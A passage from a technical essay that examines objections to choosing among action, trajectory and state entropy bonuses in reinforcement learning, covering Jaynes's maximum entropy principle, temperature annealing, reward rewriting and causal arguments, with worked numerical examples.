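### Does Jaynes's principle pick one entropy?

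E. T. Jaynes proposed that when we know only certain averages of a distribution, we should infer the highest-entropy distribution that matches them. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is based on this idea, which might seem to justify the entropy bonus directly.

Blumenthal and colleagues explain the principle through Sanov's theorem. If we draw N independent samples from a reference distribution p⁰, the probability that their frequencies look like p is roughly exp[−N · D(p‖p⁰)]. Suppose a fair die averages 4.5 over 100 rolls. The maximum entropy distribution with this average gives the six faces probabilities of 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Its divergence from the fair die is 0.18 nats, so the probability of rolling these frequencies is around exp(−18). Rolling only threes and sixes, equally often, also gives an average of 4.5, but has a probability of around exp(−110).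 If we know only the average, the maximum entropy distribution is a far better guess for the frequencies.

The maximum entropy principle gives a clear answer here because we know which quantity is uncertain, what the reference distribution is and which average was observed. For an agent, the uncertain quantity could be its actions, its trajectory or the states it visits, and each has its own maximum entropy distribution. The principle does not determine which of the three to use, and applying it to trajectories also requires a reference distribution.

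An observer tries to find out how an agent behaves, whereas a designer decides how it will behave. Blumenthal and colleagues make the same distinction. Sanov's theorem supports the result when the rewards in the formula represent observed averages. When a designer chooses the rewards to make the agent do something, no such theorem supports it, and Blumenthal and colleagues call maximum entropy a "postulate" of the method.

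The objection is strongest in inverse reinforcement learning, which really does infer behaviour from data. Even there, applying the principle to paths can give distributions that no policy could produce, so we still have to require that only the policy may vary.

### A training aid that fades

The entropy bonus may be only a training aid. It keeps the agent exploring while it learns, and as the temperature falls to zero, the optimal policy approaches one that maximises reward. If so, it is a mistake to treat the choice of entropy as a choice of goal, because the bonus is part of the training method.

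This is right when the task's reward has a single best policy, the temperature goes to zero, and the agent ends up finding that policy. The entropies then differ only in how quickly and reliably the agent finds it, and a designer can choose between them by experiment.

Often at least one condition fails. An agent exploring without rewards behaves the same at every positive temperature, because entropy is the only term in its objective. If several policies earn the maximum reward, the limiting policy as the temperature goes to zero depends on which entropy bonus is used. When both branches of the Left/Right example give equal reward, the limiting probability is still 4/5 for cumulative action entropy and 2/3 for final-state entropy.

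In practice the temperature usually stops above zero, as it does in soft actor-critic with an entropy target. Even at a small temperature, the entropy bonus can strongly affect choices between actions of similar value, though it hardly affects choices where the values are further apart. At α = 0.2, an agent choosing between two actions takes the worse one 0.7% of the time if its value is lower by 1, but 38% of the time if the difference is 0.1.

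### Moving the entropy into the reward

A more technical objection is that the objectives are not really different, because we can turn one into another by changing the reward. As we saw earlier, adding a reward for transition entropy turns cumulative action entropy into trajectory entropy, and another correction to the reward removes the bias towards end products with many paths.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues do something similar with their penalty. The entropy of the next state depends on the policy, which makes it awkward to use as a reward, so they replace it with the entropy of the environment's transition after each action. They prove that the two are equal for deterministic policies, and that some deterministic policy minimises both. For random policies they can differ. If an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between two moves, and each move always leads to a different state, the entropy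 of the next state is 1 bit per step but the replacement is zero.

Berseth and colleagues handle state entropy by enlarging the state. The reward log p(s) changes as the density model changes, so they add the model's parameters and the time step to what the agent observes. This makes the reward a fixed function of the enlarged state, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply.

This rewriting changes the objective because the density model uses only data from the current run. The agent that tosses a coin to choose one of two rooms and then stays there has high state entropy across runs. But in each run the model soon predicts the agent's room almost perfectly, so the agent earns nearly the highest possible reward. As we saw, state entropy across runs may have no equivalent fixed reward.

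The objection succeeds where the rewriting is exact, but it undermines the idea that probability theory determines the choice of entropy. If swapping one entropy for another has the same effect as changing the reward, then choosing an entropy is like choosing a reward, which designers already accept they have to do.

### Only the actions are under control

The last objection is that causality favours action entropy over the alternatives. In the bridge example, the robot controls whether it crosses but not whether the bridge holds. On this argument, the objective should therefore let the policy vary but keep the environment's dynamics fixed, and Levine's derivation then produces action entropy.

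Causality rules out the optimistic agent, which plans as though it could influence the bridge. It also gives a reason not to count noise when measuring the variety of an agent's own choices. These substantial successes explain why the causal form became standard for predicting behaviour in random environments.

But holding the dynamics fixed only limits which distributions the agent can produce and doesn't rank them. A robot cannot control the traffic at a junction, but it can choose how often to go there. Its policy therefore affects trajectory entropy and state entropy as well as action entropy, even with the dynamics fixed. As in the courier example, an observer may care about these effects.

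Causality does not even determine whether the objective should include action entropy. Maximising expected reward alone assumes the same limits on what the robot can control, and it gives action entropy a weight of zero. A designer could also make the weight negative without giving the robot any control over the bridge.
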